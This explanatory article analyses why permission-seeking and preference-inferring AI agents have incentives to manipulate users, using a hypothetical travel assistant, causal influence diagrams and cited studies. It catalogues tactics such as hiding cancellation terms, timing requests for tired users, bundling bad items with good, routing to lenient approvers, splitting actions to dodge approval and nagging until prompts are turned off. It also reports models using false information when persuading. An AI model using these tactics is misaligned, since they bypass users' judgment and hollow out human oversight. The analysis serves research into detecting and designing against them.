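# Manipulation incentives in AI agents that ask permission and in agents that infer preferences

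## Asking permission, inferring preferences, and what counts as manipulation

An AI agent is a software system that acts for a person, for instance by booking a flight or moving money, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Its builder must decide how the person's wishes will govern its actions. A *permission-seeking agent* can take certain actions only after the person has explicitly agreed, and the person's yes to a specific request is a *grant*. A *preference-inferring agent* uses the person's choices, ratings or words to estimate what they want, then acts on that estimate.

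Both designs are meant to keep the agent acting as the person wishes. But they also make the agent's success depend on the person's permission or preferences, so training that rewards success can end up rewarding the agent for changing what the person permits or prefers. Some ways of doing this are harmless, such as supplying a useful fact, but others are manipulation.

### Dana's travel assistant

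Suppose an AI assistant books work travel for a hypothetical manager called Dana. The permission-seeking version can search and compare options freely, but it needs Dana's approval for each large booking, such as a non-refundable block of hotel rooms for a team meeting. The preference-inferring version learns what Dana likes from the trips she picks and the ratings she gives afterwards, and it books without asking.

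Suppose a proposed large booking is worth +10 to Dana with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If she approves every proposal, she gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 per proposal on average, which is worse than the 0 she gets by refusing them all. If she is well informed and approves only the good ones, she averages 0.6 × 10 = 6. The benefit of asking her therefore comes entirely from her judgment, and an assistant that gets her approval without engaging that judgment leaves her worse off than having no assistant.

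The well-informed Dana is an idealization. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners who use AI agents, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on the perceived risk of the task, their trust in the agent, time, and fatigue. A real Dana would probably land between 6 and −2, depending on the day.

Some real products resemble the permission-seeking version. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests: AI guardrails, in which a model decides which actions to allow. Users could not always control these guardrails. Recommender systems, which choose posts or videos based on a user's past behavior, resemble the preference-inferring version. So does reinforcement learning from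 human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, which first fits a model of people's preferences to their feedback and then trains the chatbot to score well on that model.

### Objective, reward, policy and horizon

An agent's *objective* is the quantity that its training or design maximizes. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trying actions and receiving a score, called the *reward*, at each step. The objective is usually the expected sum of rewards, with later ones counting for less. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. For example, part of a policy might be "if Dana has a 9 a.m. meeting abroad, propose a flight the evening before." Training searches for a policy that scores well on the objective, so the designer's intentions affect the search only to the extent that the objective captures them.

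The *horizon* is how many future steps count in the objective. If only the next rating counts, a preference-inferring assistant does best by finding a trip that suits Dana's current preferences. If a year of ratings counts, the assistant might do better by steering her toward a single hotel chain that it can always book, even if that means a few poor ratings early on. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training over long horizons gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Researchers sometimes call the resulting behavior user tampering. A short horizon still leaves some opportunities for manipulation, because the wording of a single permission request can benefit the agent immediately.

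### Where the worry came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *User maximization*, a short note on the AI alignment wiki Arbital last edited in March 2016, is an early general statement of the problem. Suppose a designer tells an AI to choose whichever policy maximizes the probability that the user's instructions get carried out. If the formula treats the instructions as something the AI's policy can affect, rather than as fixed, the AI can raise the probability by getting the user to give easier instructions. The designer has in effect "told the AI to optimize the user". Similarly, an assistant scored on the share of Dana's travel requests it fulfils does better if Dana stops asking for awkward five-city trips. Yudkowsky's parent page, *User manipulation*, argues more broadly that when pursuing a goal involves dealing with people, influencing them becomes useful as a means unless the designer specifically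 prevents it.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applied this worry to social media. Social media algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell argued that an algorithm can raise click-through more by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become more predictable, than by showing them things they like. He also argued that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, and he blamed such algorithms for a good deal of recent political history.

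*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*, an April 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned that last step. It granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but expressed doubt that deployed ones already did. Making a person more predictable is hard, and any gain from it might be negligible next to the much larger gain from matching the tastes the person already has. Showing someone a new channel can also change what they click on without changing what they want. The objection seems right, but it concerns what particular systems had done by 2021 and doesn't refute the argument about their objectives.

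Russell's remedy in the book is a kind of preference-inferring agent whose only objective is to realize human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behavior. Russell acknowledges that the worry applies to this agent too. His later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, lists among the open problems how to ensure that such systems have no incentive to change people's preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy".

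### Incentive, capability, intention and behavior

The forum dispute shows how easily a claim about a system's objective turns into a claim about its behavior. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases the reward the system receives in training. If the assistant's objective counts the permissions Dana grants, and leaving the cancellation terms out of a request makes Dana more likely to grant it, then the assistant has an incentive to leave them out, even if it has never done so. Researchers can look for incentives before training anything, often with causal influence diagrams, graphs that link an agent's decisions to their effects and to its objective.

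An agent's incentives depend on what it can bring about as well as on its objective. An assistant that can send only a fixed form with a hotel name, a price and two buttons has few ways to sway Dana. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little influence over people will probably have no incentive to change them, whereas one that can influence them easily often will. Making an assistant more fluent can therefore create an incentive to influence people even if its objective stays the same.

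Even a capable system may not act on an incentive, because it was trained too briefly, had too little data, or settled on a mediocre policy during training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the objective alone doesn't determine what the system will do. A recommender scores 1 if a user watches and 0 if not. The user prefers either comedy or drama, the recommender can infer which, and the user will watch anything that matches this taste or anything addictive. Always matching the user's taste and always showing addictive content both score 1, so an observer has to examine the trained system to learn whether it follows the helpful policy or the manipulative one.

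Intention is harder to identify in a machine. Ward and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well, the car's destruction is a side effect, because he would still have a reason to set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed some other way.

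Now suppose that the assistant sends Dana a request without the cancellation terms, and she says yes. To see why it left them out, we can imagine that the full message were certain to get a yes too. If the assistant would then do just as well by sending the full message, it left the terms out to get the yes. If the short message would still score higher because the assistant's objective penalizes length, brevity was at least part of the reason. The assistant behaves the same way in both cases, and Dana loses just as much if the booking is a bad one.

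How often a system uses manipulative tactics is different from how well they work, though people tend to confuse the two. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured them separately for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which covers nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much participants changed their beliefs or actions. Counting suspicious phrases in the assistant's messages would therefore not reliably show whether those messages had changed Dana's decisions.

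### Informing, persuading, deceiving and manipulating

In the example of the block of hotel rooms, suppose the date of the team meeting is still unsettled. The assistant informs Dana if it tells her the price, the cancellation terms and that the date may move. It persuades her if it also argues openly for booking now, with reasons she can check, such as how quickly the hotel filled up last year. Akbulut and colleagues call this rational persuasion, and they note that it works only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

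The agent deceives her if it gets her to believe something false, most simply by describing the block as refundable. A literally true statement can also deceive her, such as "most hotels on this list refund in full" when this hotel doesn't. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by talking about real, recent plane crashes.

*Manipulation* here means influence that works by bypassing or distorting a person's judgment rather than informing it. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but the assistant could also manipulate Dana without misleading her, by sending the request at 11 p.m. because she approves more when tired, or by repeating it until she gives in. Coercion is different because it leaves a person's judgment intact and removes the acceptable options. The assistant would be coercing Dana if it refused to book her flight home until she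 approved the hotel.

Authors define manipulation differently. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a harmful kind of persuasion, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion and defines it as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The boundary matters for an agent that asks permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports a widely held view in medical ethics that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. If the same is true of permission given to an AI agent, a grant obtained by manipulation passes the software's check but isn't valid permission.

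### Four criteria and the disputes about them

Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition of manipulation by AI systems. They identified four criteria that definitions draw on (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), and each has problems.

An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may ignore the incentive, as above, or manipulate without one, for example by imitating manipulative writing in its training data. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Designers can also change incentives, which is a good reason to study them even if a definition of manipulation leaves them out.

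To judge intent, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. But without an intent requirement, the definition would include a system that stumbled on a covert, harmful message once while trying actions at random, which seems too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Klenk proposes negligence instead: a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals real reasons to the person. This fits an assistant that gains only when permission is granted fairly well, because its objective gives no weight to whether Dana understood the booking. But Klenk still treats disregard as a state of mind, and it isn't obvious that a trained policy has one.

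Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. The encyclopedia gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as counterexamples, since people usually notice them and they still look like manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy that sometimes fails. The counterexamples seem decisive for permission requests, because Dana can see that the assistant has asked her six times, and the sixth request may still work.

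Judging influence by its harm leaves open who decides what is harmful. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that nudges someone to stand up. If the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge may serve them, but if it mainly serves an insurer's compliance rule, it may be exploitative. Carroll and colleagues discuss one response, which is to count all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, a tutoring system would be manipulative for changing what students believe about mathematics. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm from outcome harm. In their account, manipulation always does process harm because it subverts a person's reasoning, while outcome harm depends on what the person then believes or does. If the assistant wears Dana down into approving a booking that turns out to be worth +10, there is process harm but no outcome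 harm.

Even the outcome is hard to score for the preference-inferring assistant, because the +10 and −20 assume that Dana's tastes don't change. If a year of bookings has taught her to like the hotel chain that the assistant finds easiest to book, a trip there might be worth +10 by her new tastes and much less by her old ones. Using her old tastes as the baseline treats every change as harm, although people's tastes change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers instead try to estimate how a person's preferences would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues observe that choosing what to compare the system with then becomes the value judgment. Dana's assistant might be compared with a different assistant, a human travel agent, or Dana booking everything herself.

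## Drawing the causal diagram and reading off the incentives

We can find out whether an assistant could gain from a change in Dana's tastes without making a value judgment about whether the change harms her. We draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which every arrow stands for a causal effect, and apply a rule for reading it. Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used them to work out what an AI agent would gain from observing or influencing.

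### Drawing the diagram

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, analyses a recommender that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. The recommender's designers want posts that suit the user's interests, without the polarising effect that Russell feared. The analysis has four steps.

1. List the variables: what the agent chooses, what its objective counts, and anything that might carry an effect from one to the other. Here they are the posts, the user's original opinions, the user's influenced opinions (those held after seeing the posts) and the clicks. Opinions need two nodes because the diagram can't contain loops, so a variable that changes over time gets a node for each time that matters.
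2. Give each variable a type. A *decision node*, usually a rectangle, is something the agent chooses. A *utility node*, often a diamond, is something the objective counts. Everything else is a *chance node*. The posts are the decision, the clicks are the utility, and both sets of opinions are chance nodes.
3. Draw an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Original opinions affect influenced opinions, and so do the posts. Clicks depend on the posts and on the influenced opinions. An arrow into a decision node has a special meaning: the agent observes that variable before it chooses.
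4. Start at the decision and follow the arrows forward to the utility, noting every node on the way.

Two routes lead from posts to clicks, one direct and one through influenced opinions. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when its decision can change its expected score by way of that variable. Clicks and influenced opinions both meet this condition, but original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the posts. The incentive on clicks is expected, since the system exists to maximize them, but the incentive on influenced opinions is worrying. Carey explains that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could raise the agent's expected score.

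The same routine finds incentives even in systems that look passive. Everitt and colleagues consider a question-answering system that earns a reward when its answer proves correct. If someone asks whether a company will go bankrupt this week and investors trust the system, a "yes" may scare them into causing the bankruptcy. The diagram therefore has a path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward. Cutting the path at either end removes the incentive. One proposal, the counterfactual oracle, uses a coin toss to decide which end to cut. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is fixed at 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system earns a reward for accuracy.

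### What the test detects

A *structural causal influence model* is a causal diagram plus the details needed to calculate with it. Each variable other than a decision has a function that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and its own random background factor. The model also specifies the probabilities of the background factors, which variables count as utility, and what the agent observes before each decision. The agent's policy supplies the functions for the decisions. Once the policy is specified, we can use the model to answer "what if" questions about the same user by holding the background factors fixed and changing one thing.

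Suppose, with invented figures, that the recommender can show a user either political or apolitical posts. Political posts leave this user polarised, and apolitical posts leave the user moderate. Daily clicks depend on both the posts and the opinions:

| | User is moderate | User is polarised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apolitical posts | 5 | 3 |
| Political posts | 4 | 8 |

The best policy is to show political posts, which earn 8 clicks, compared with 5 for apolitical posts. To test whether the user's opinions are part of the reason, we can keep the political posts but give the user the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. Clicks then fall to 4. Since clicks changed while the posts stayed the same, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

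This is a *nested counterfactual*, one "what if" inside another. Write W(d) for the value that a variable W would take if the agent made some alternative decision d, and U(W(d)) for the agent's total utility if W took that value while the agent kept to its actual policy. In Carey's definition, W has an instrumental control incentive in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(W(d)) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes],

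where E means the expected value. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy acts on the world only through W, and the other acts in all the remaining ways. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, W has the incentive. In the example, the first copy sets the user's opinions and the second fills the screen.

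Carey proves that the path test matches this definition as closely as any test based on arrows alone could. If no path runs from the decision through W to utility, then either the decision can't change W or W can't change utility, so replacing W with W(d) makes no difference in any model with that diagram. If there is such a path, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. In that model, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, and resetting W to its value under 0 drops utility to 0.

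The thesis extends a 2021 conference paper that introduced the concept, and adds a comparison with intention. Carey calls the test from Ward and colleagues additive intent, because it adds a guarantee of the outcome to some other action. Under Carey's new subtractive test, an agent intends an outcome if the chosen action would have done no better than the alternative without its effect on that outcome. The two tests can give different results. Apolitical posts shown to an already polarised user would earn 3 clicks, far short of the 8 from political posts, so the additive test finds no intent to change opinions. Political posts that left the user moderate would earn 4, less than the 5 from apolitical posts, so the subtractive test does find it. The subtractive result seems better here, because the political posts are worth showing only if they change the user. Both kinds of intent have the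 same path test as the incentive, so the diagram can't separate them.

### Value of control and side effects

*Value of control*, an older concept from decision analysis, is how much an agent's best expected score would rise if the agent could set a given variable. In Carey's example, a player scores 1 for correctly guessing how an unseen fair coin has landed. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a player who could place the coin would score 1, so the value of controlling the coin is 0.5. But the guess doesn't move the coin, so the player has no instrumental control incentive on it.

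Similarly, the recommender might earn more clicks if the user's original opinions had been polarised, but it can't change those original opinions. A variable passes the test for value of control if there is a directed path from it to utility after deleting arrows into the decision from observations that can't improve the decision. A variable can pass even if the agent can't influence it.

That makes value of control a poor guide to what an agent will do, but a designer can still use it to decide what to protect in case the diagram is missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that diagrams only approximate reality, and that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. A missing arrow can also be much more mundane. Dana's assistant would get more bookings through if her company's spending limit were higher, but it can't change the limit.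 If someone gives it permission to edit the file that holds the limit, the diagram will be missing an arrow from the assistant's actions to the limit.

A side effect is the reverse case, where the agent changes a variable but gains nothing by doing so. If the recommender keeps its user up late but the lost sleep doesn't affect clicks, no causal path runs from its decision through sleep to its utility. The recommender then has no instrumental control incentive on sleep, even though its recommendations cause the user to lose sleep.

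Opinions can also change as a side effect. Suppose political posts earned 8 clicks whether the user was moderate or polarised. The system would still show them and the user would still end up polarised, but resetting the user's opinions would leave the score at 8. For such cases, Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from where some baseline policy would have left it. An impact incentive is possible whenever the variable and some utility node are both downstream of the decision in the diagram. Ruling out an instrumental control incentive on opinions therefore doesn't show that the system will leave them unchanged.

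### When the diagram is wrong

The user's preferences are the easiest variable to leave out of the diagram, because nobody observes them directly. If an engineer includes only posts and clicks, which the server records, and draws one arrow from posts to clicks, then clicks are the only variable that passes the test, and the recommender looks harmless. The system is the same, but the single arrow now includes the effect that posts have on clicks by changing the user's opinions.

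The mistake wouldn't be visible in the records, which would show 8 clicks for political posts and 5 for apolitical ones whether the user's opinions had shifted or the user had liked politics all along. The 4 clicks that reveal the incentive are what political posts would get if the user's opinions were still moderate, a combination that never occurs in this example. Estimating such a number requires assumptions about how opinions form, or data from before they shifted.

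A subtler mistake is to include the user's opinions but treat them as fixed, with an arrow from opinions to clicks and none from posts to opinions. Opinions then have value of control but fail the path test, because the engineer has assumed that posts don't change opinions, which the analysis was supposed to check.

Even when the diagram includes every variable, the answer can depend on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey describes a system trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent, its objective is the reward, and the future state of the world lies on the path from action to reward and passes the test. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its objective is the estimate, and its effect on the world is a side effect. Both diagrams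 describe the same system, and Carey points out that harmful influence can be just as finely tuned to the reward under the second.

Everitt and colleagues find the same problem in actor-critic systems, where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor can behave as if it were controlling the world to get reward, although it fails the single-agent test. Carey leaves open which diagram is correct. The diagram that includes the training reward is probably the safer choice for finding manipulation, because that reward shapes the estimates or scores.

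In 2019, Everitt and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis for several possible structures when the true one is uncertain. Each repetition takes little work because it only requires tracing arrows. Carey mentions a Python library that automates analysis of these diagrams. A cautious builder could investigate any variable that passes the test in at least one plausible diagram.

### What the arrows leave out

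A path shows that an incentive is possible, but the numbers in the model determine whether it exists and how large it is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that the graph can therefore overestimate incentives. They also cite a proof that variables connected in a causal graph are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and think a similar result probably holds for incentives. If so, paths with no incentive at all should be rare, but an incentive worth one extra click in a million would still count. A diagram with every conceivable arrow will therefore show incentives nearly everywhere, and leaving out the weak arrows requires guessing which ones are weak.

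The definition also assumes an optimal policy, but an agent may act on a mistaken model of the world. A recommender whose model wrongly predicts that angry users click more may make users angry, even though the true diagram shows no incentive to do so.

When an agent makes many decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only when both are set to 9. The agent gains by controlling the second dial only if it has set the first to 9. An analyst can still rule out incentives one decision at a time by treating all the other decisions as chance nodes. Carey shows that a variable that fails the path test in the resulting diagram has no instrumental control incentive at that decision, whether or not the agent's other choices are optimal.

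A diagram that treats Dana's answer as a chance node assumes that she responds to messages in a fixed way, but people adapt. If she learns that the assistant tends to leave out bad news, she may start reading the terms herself, which would reduce the assistant's gain from leaving it out. Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that such reactions can undermine single-agent analysis, and they were working on extensions that cover several decisions and several agents.

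The test also does not show which way the agent would try to influence a variable. If a designer penalizes the recommender for moving opinions away from a baseline, opinions affect the objective through the penalty and so pass the test, but this time the system may score better by keeping them from changing.

### Telling an honest request from a slanted one

For a permission-seeking agent, the most serious gap is that honest and slanted requests can have the same diagram. Suppose the permission-seeking version of Dana's assistant earns a point for each booking she approves. The simplest diagram runs from the message to her answer to the objective. A message follows that path whether it sets out the cancellation terms or hides them, so her answer passes the test in both cases. That result is correct, because giving someone relevant facts can also change what they decide.

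Splitting the nodes makes the difference easier to find. The decision becomes what the message includes and when the assistant sends it. Two chance nodes go between the decision and Dana's answer: her belief about the booking and how tired she is when she reads the message. The actual cancellation terms get their own node, which has an arrow to the booking's value to Dana and another to the decision, because the assistant can look the terms up. The diagram now has one path through Dana's belief and another through her tiredness. Tiredness passes the test, and that alone is a warning sign, because influencing her answer through tiredness bypasses her judgment.

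The nested counterfactual can then divide up the gain, provided that the alternative decision d is an honest one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant's best policy is to send a message at 11 p.m. without the terms, which gets a yes 90% of the time. A full message sent in the afternoon gets a yes 60% of the time. Suppose also that Dana would say yes 70% of the time if she got the late message but believed what the full one would have told her. Correcting her belief then removes 20 of the 30 percentage points, and the other 10 come from her tiredness.

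Dana's belief would also pass the test if the assistant were honest, because she may approve a booking after correctly learning that it is refundable. The diagram has the same arrows whether her belief is true or false. But a builder who draws belief as a separate node knows what to measure. The builder can ask Dana to state the cancellation terms before she approves or declines the booking, then compare her answer with the actual terms.

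## Why an agent that needs permission gains from securing a yes

Checking what Dana understands before she approves a booking is worthwhile only if the assistant could gain from a misunderstanding, which depends on its objective. Suppose the permission-seeking version earns 10 points for each large booking that goes through and 0 otherwise, a simple way to reward an assistant for getting things done. As before, the figures for Dana are illustrative.

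### The diagram for a permission gate

A *permission gate* blocks an action until a person agrees to it. The shortest useful diagram of one has five nodes in a row:

request → Dana's belief → her grant → the booking → the assistant's score

This diagram adds the booking to the earlier diagram of Dana's answer. The booking goes through only if she grants permission, and its real value to her is a separate node with no arrow to the score.

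Dana's belief, her permission and the booking all lie between the request and the score, so all three pass the path test from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). For a bad booking that she would approve only if the terms were missing, either correcting her belief or changing her yes to a no cuts the score from 10 to 0.

An agent that asks permission because asking gets things done must gain from a yes. A designer who deletes an arrow to remove the incentive on the grant also removes either the need for permission or the assistant's own reason to ask for it. Without the arrow from grant to booking, the assistant books regardless of Dana's answer. If nothing in the request can affect her answer, asking achieves nothing. Without the arrow from booking to score, the assistant gains nothing from a booking and has no reason of its own to ask for one. The designer could still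 make it ask by a fixed rule, or reward it for asking whatever the answer, and some of the remedies for this incentive work that way.

The incentive to get a yes can lead the agent to find a better hotel, so it isn't bad in itself. The risk of manipulation comes from the incentive to influence Dana's belief, because her belief depends on the agent's message as well as the facts, and the agent's score doesn't depend on whether the belief is true.

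### What a yes is worth

If Dana is well informed, she approves only the 60% of proposals that are good for her, so the assistant's expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points per proposal. If she always says yes, its expected reward rises to 10, while her own expected benefit falls from +6 to −2. The assistant's extra 4 points come entirely from bad bookings (0.4 × 10), which lower her expected benefit by 8 (0.4 × 20).

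More generally, if a full request gets a yes with probability *p* and a slanted one with probability *q*, slanting is worth 10 × (*q* − *p*) to the assistant, minus any loss it incurs by slanting. The formula leaves out Dana's loss, so the assistant would gain just as much from her yes if she stood to lose 2,000 from a bad booking instead of 20. If the assistant's objective were instead Dana's own benefit, the case researchers study in the off-switch game, her refusal of a bad booking would help the assistant too.

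The assistant can capture most of the gain without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A fully informative investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, or 60% of defendants. The prosecutor reports every result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

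The same method works on Dana. She breaks even on a booking that is two-thirds likely to be good, because 2/3 × 10 equals 1/3 × 20. Suppose the assistant chooses a screening check that clears every good booking and three-quarters of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposed bookings, it clears 60 good ones and 30 bad ones, so a cleared booking is exactly two-thirds likely to be good. If she approves when she breaks even, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, she says yes to all 90.

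| How Dana decides | Yeses | Assistant's expected score | Dana's expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Knows which bookings are good | 60% | 6 | +6 |
| Relies on the assistant's chosen check | 90% | 9 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 10 | −2 |

It's debatable whether the chosen check manipulates her, since she reasons correctly from accurate reports. But she ends up no better off than if she had refused everything.

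### Stricter approvers

By persuasion, the assistant can gain at most 10 points times the share of proposals that would otherwise be refused. If Dana is well informed, that is 4 points per proposal. If she becomes more cautious and also refuses half of the good bookings, she refuses 70% of proposals, and the possible gain rises to 7 points. If an approver already says yes to 95% of proposals, the assistant can gain at most half a point.

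Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why a default of no favors the persuader. If a judge would acquit by default, evidence that lowers the judge's confidence in guilt doesn't hurt the prosecutor, while evidence that raises it can win a conviction. If Dana would approve bookings without any information about them, the assistant would do best to tell her nothing.

A large possible gain may still be hard to get. Suppose Dana is strict in a different sense and wants to be 80% sure that a booking is good before she approves it. The truthful check that gets the most approvals then gets a yes for 75% of proposals (0.6 ÷ 0.8), down from 90%. If she insists on certainty, it gets a yes for 60%, the same as full disclosure. So a high standard of evidence protects her from an assistant that selects its evidence but reports it truthfully.

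The standard offers less protection against invented evidence, which an agent can make as strong as the standard requires. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to persuade a stubborn listener used false information in nearly every conversation, compared with 73% of conversations when the listener was neutral.

### Where the pressure can act

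The single request node represents several choices by the agent, any of which can change Dana's answer. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who supervise coding agents. It shows where an agent would gain from a slanted policy, whether or not any agent has learned one.

The agent's most obvious choice is what to include in the request and what to leave out. Many products already show so little that an agent would hardly need to hide anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identified uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports it examined. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but a yes authorizes whatever code the script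 contains. In Dana's case, the request could name the hotel and the price but put the cancellation terms behind a link.

The timing of a request matters because the user's attention fades. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and, partway through, saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing these prompts with automated review, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Dana would. The decline within a session still suggests that an assistant could gain by saving a doubtful request for the end of a long run of easy ones.

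If several people can approve Dana's travel, the agent can also gain by choosing whom to ask. Suppose her deputy approves 80% of proposals and she approves 60%. Sending everything to the deputy is then worth 2 extra points per proposal. Real approvers also vary. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience doesn't simply make people more lenient.

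Bundling can work even when the approver is well informed. Suppose a flight is worth +25 to Dana and the hotel that goes with it is worth −20. If the assistant asks about them separately, she approves only the flight. If it offers them as a package she can't split, accepting is worth +5 and refusing 0, so she accepts. The assistant completes two bookings and earns 20 instead of 10, while Dana gets 5 instead of 25.

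An agent that expects users to reject its whole plan might also do better by asking permission for one step at a time. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is loose, since most individual requests are probably for harmless commands.

An agent that decides for itself which actions need permission can avoid a refusal by not asking. Dana's assistant could split a block of 20 rooms into four bookings of five, each too small to need her approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios in which an agent might need to check with a user. Every model asked less often when it had to carry out the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

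Pochampally's experiment didn't reward models for skipping the question, so its results aren't evidence that this incentive caused the gap. They do show that a model's opinion about when to ask is a poor predictor of when it will. Three of the models followed written permission rules almost perfectly in separate tests, which suggests that a fixed spending limit would give a model less room to skip asking than an instruction to ask about anything important.

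A refusal can also change what an agent asks about next. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this approach complied with the refusals.

Over a longer horizon, the assistant can gain if Dana is generally ready to agree. If she approves the next 20 proposals in advance, it earns 200 points, compared with an expected 120 if she makes an informed decision on each. It could therefore gain by asking about trivial things until she turns the questions off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off at least some such questions, either by bypassing permission checks or by choosing not to see further prompts for shell commands.

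Asking to see every request doesn't guarantee scrutiny. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules. In that group, 148 actions outside the assigned task went through, 133 of them after a participant had approved them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* lists deterministic enforcement, which guarantees that no action gets past the rules, among the main concerns of permission research. Perfect enforcement wouldn't have stopped any of the 133 approved actions, because the permission check had worked as intended.

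### Permission and training reward

So far, Dana's yes has mattered only because it lets the assistant book. Approval can also be a training signal, with a person's judgment of an action becoming part of the reward the agent learns from. If the hotel sells out after Dana agrees but before the assistant can book, an assistant rewarded for completed bookings gets no reward, while one rewarded for her approval gets full reward.

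Both assistants can gain by making a poor proposal look good, but they also have different incentives about when to ask. The one rewarded for bookings gains from splitting or reclassifying a booking so that it never has to ask. The one rewarded for approval gains nothing by not asking, and may do better to ask more often about things Dana is sure to like and to drop a profitable booking that she would dislike.

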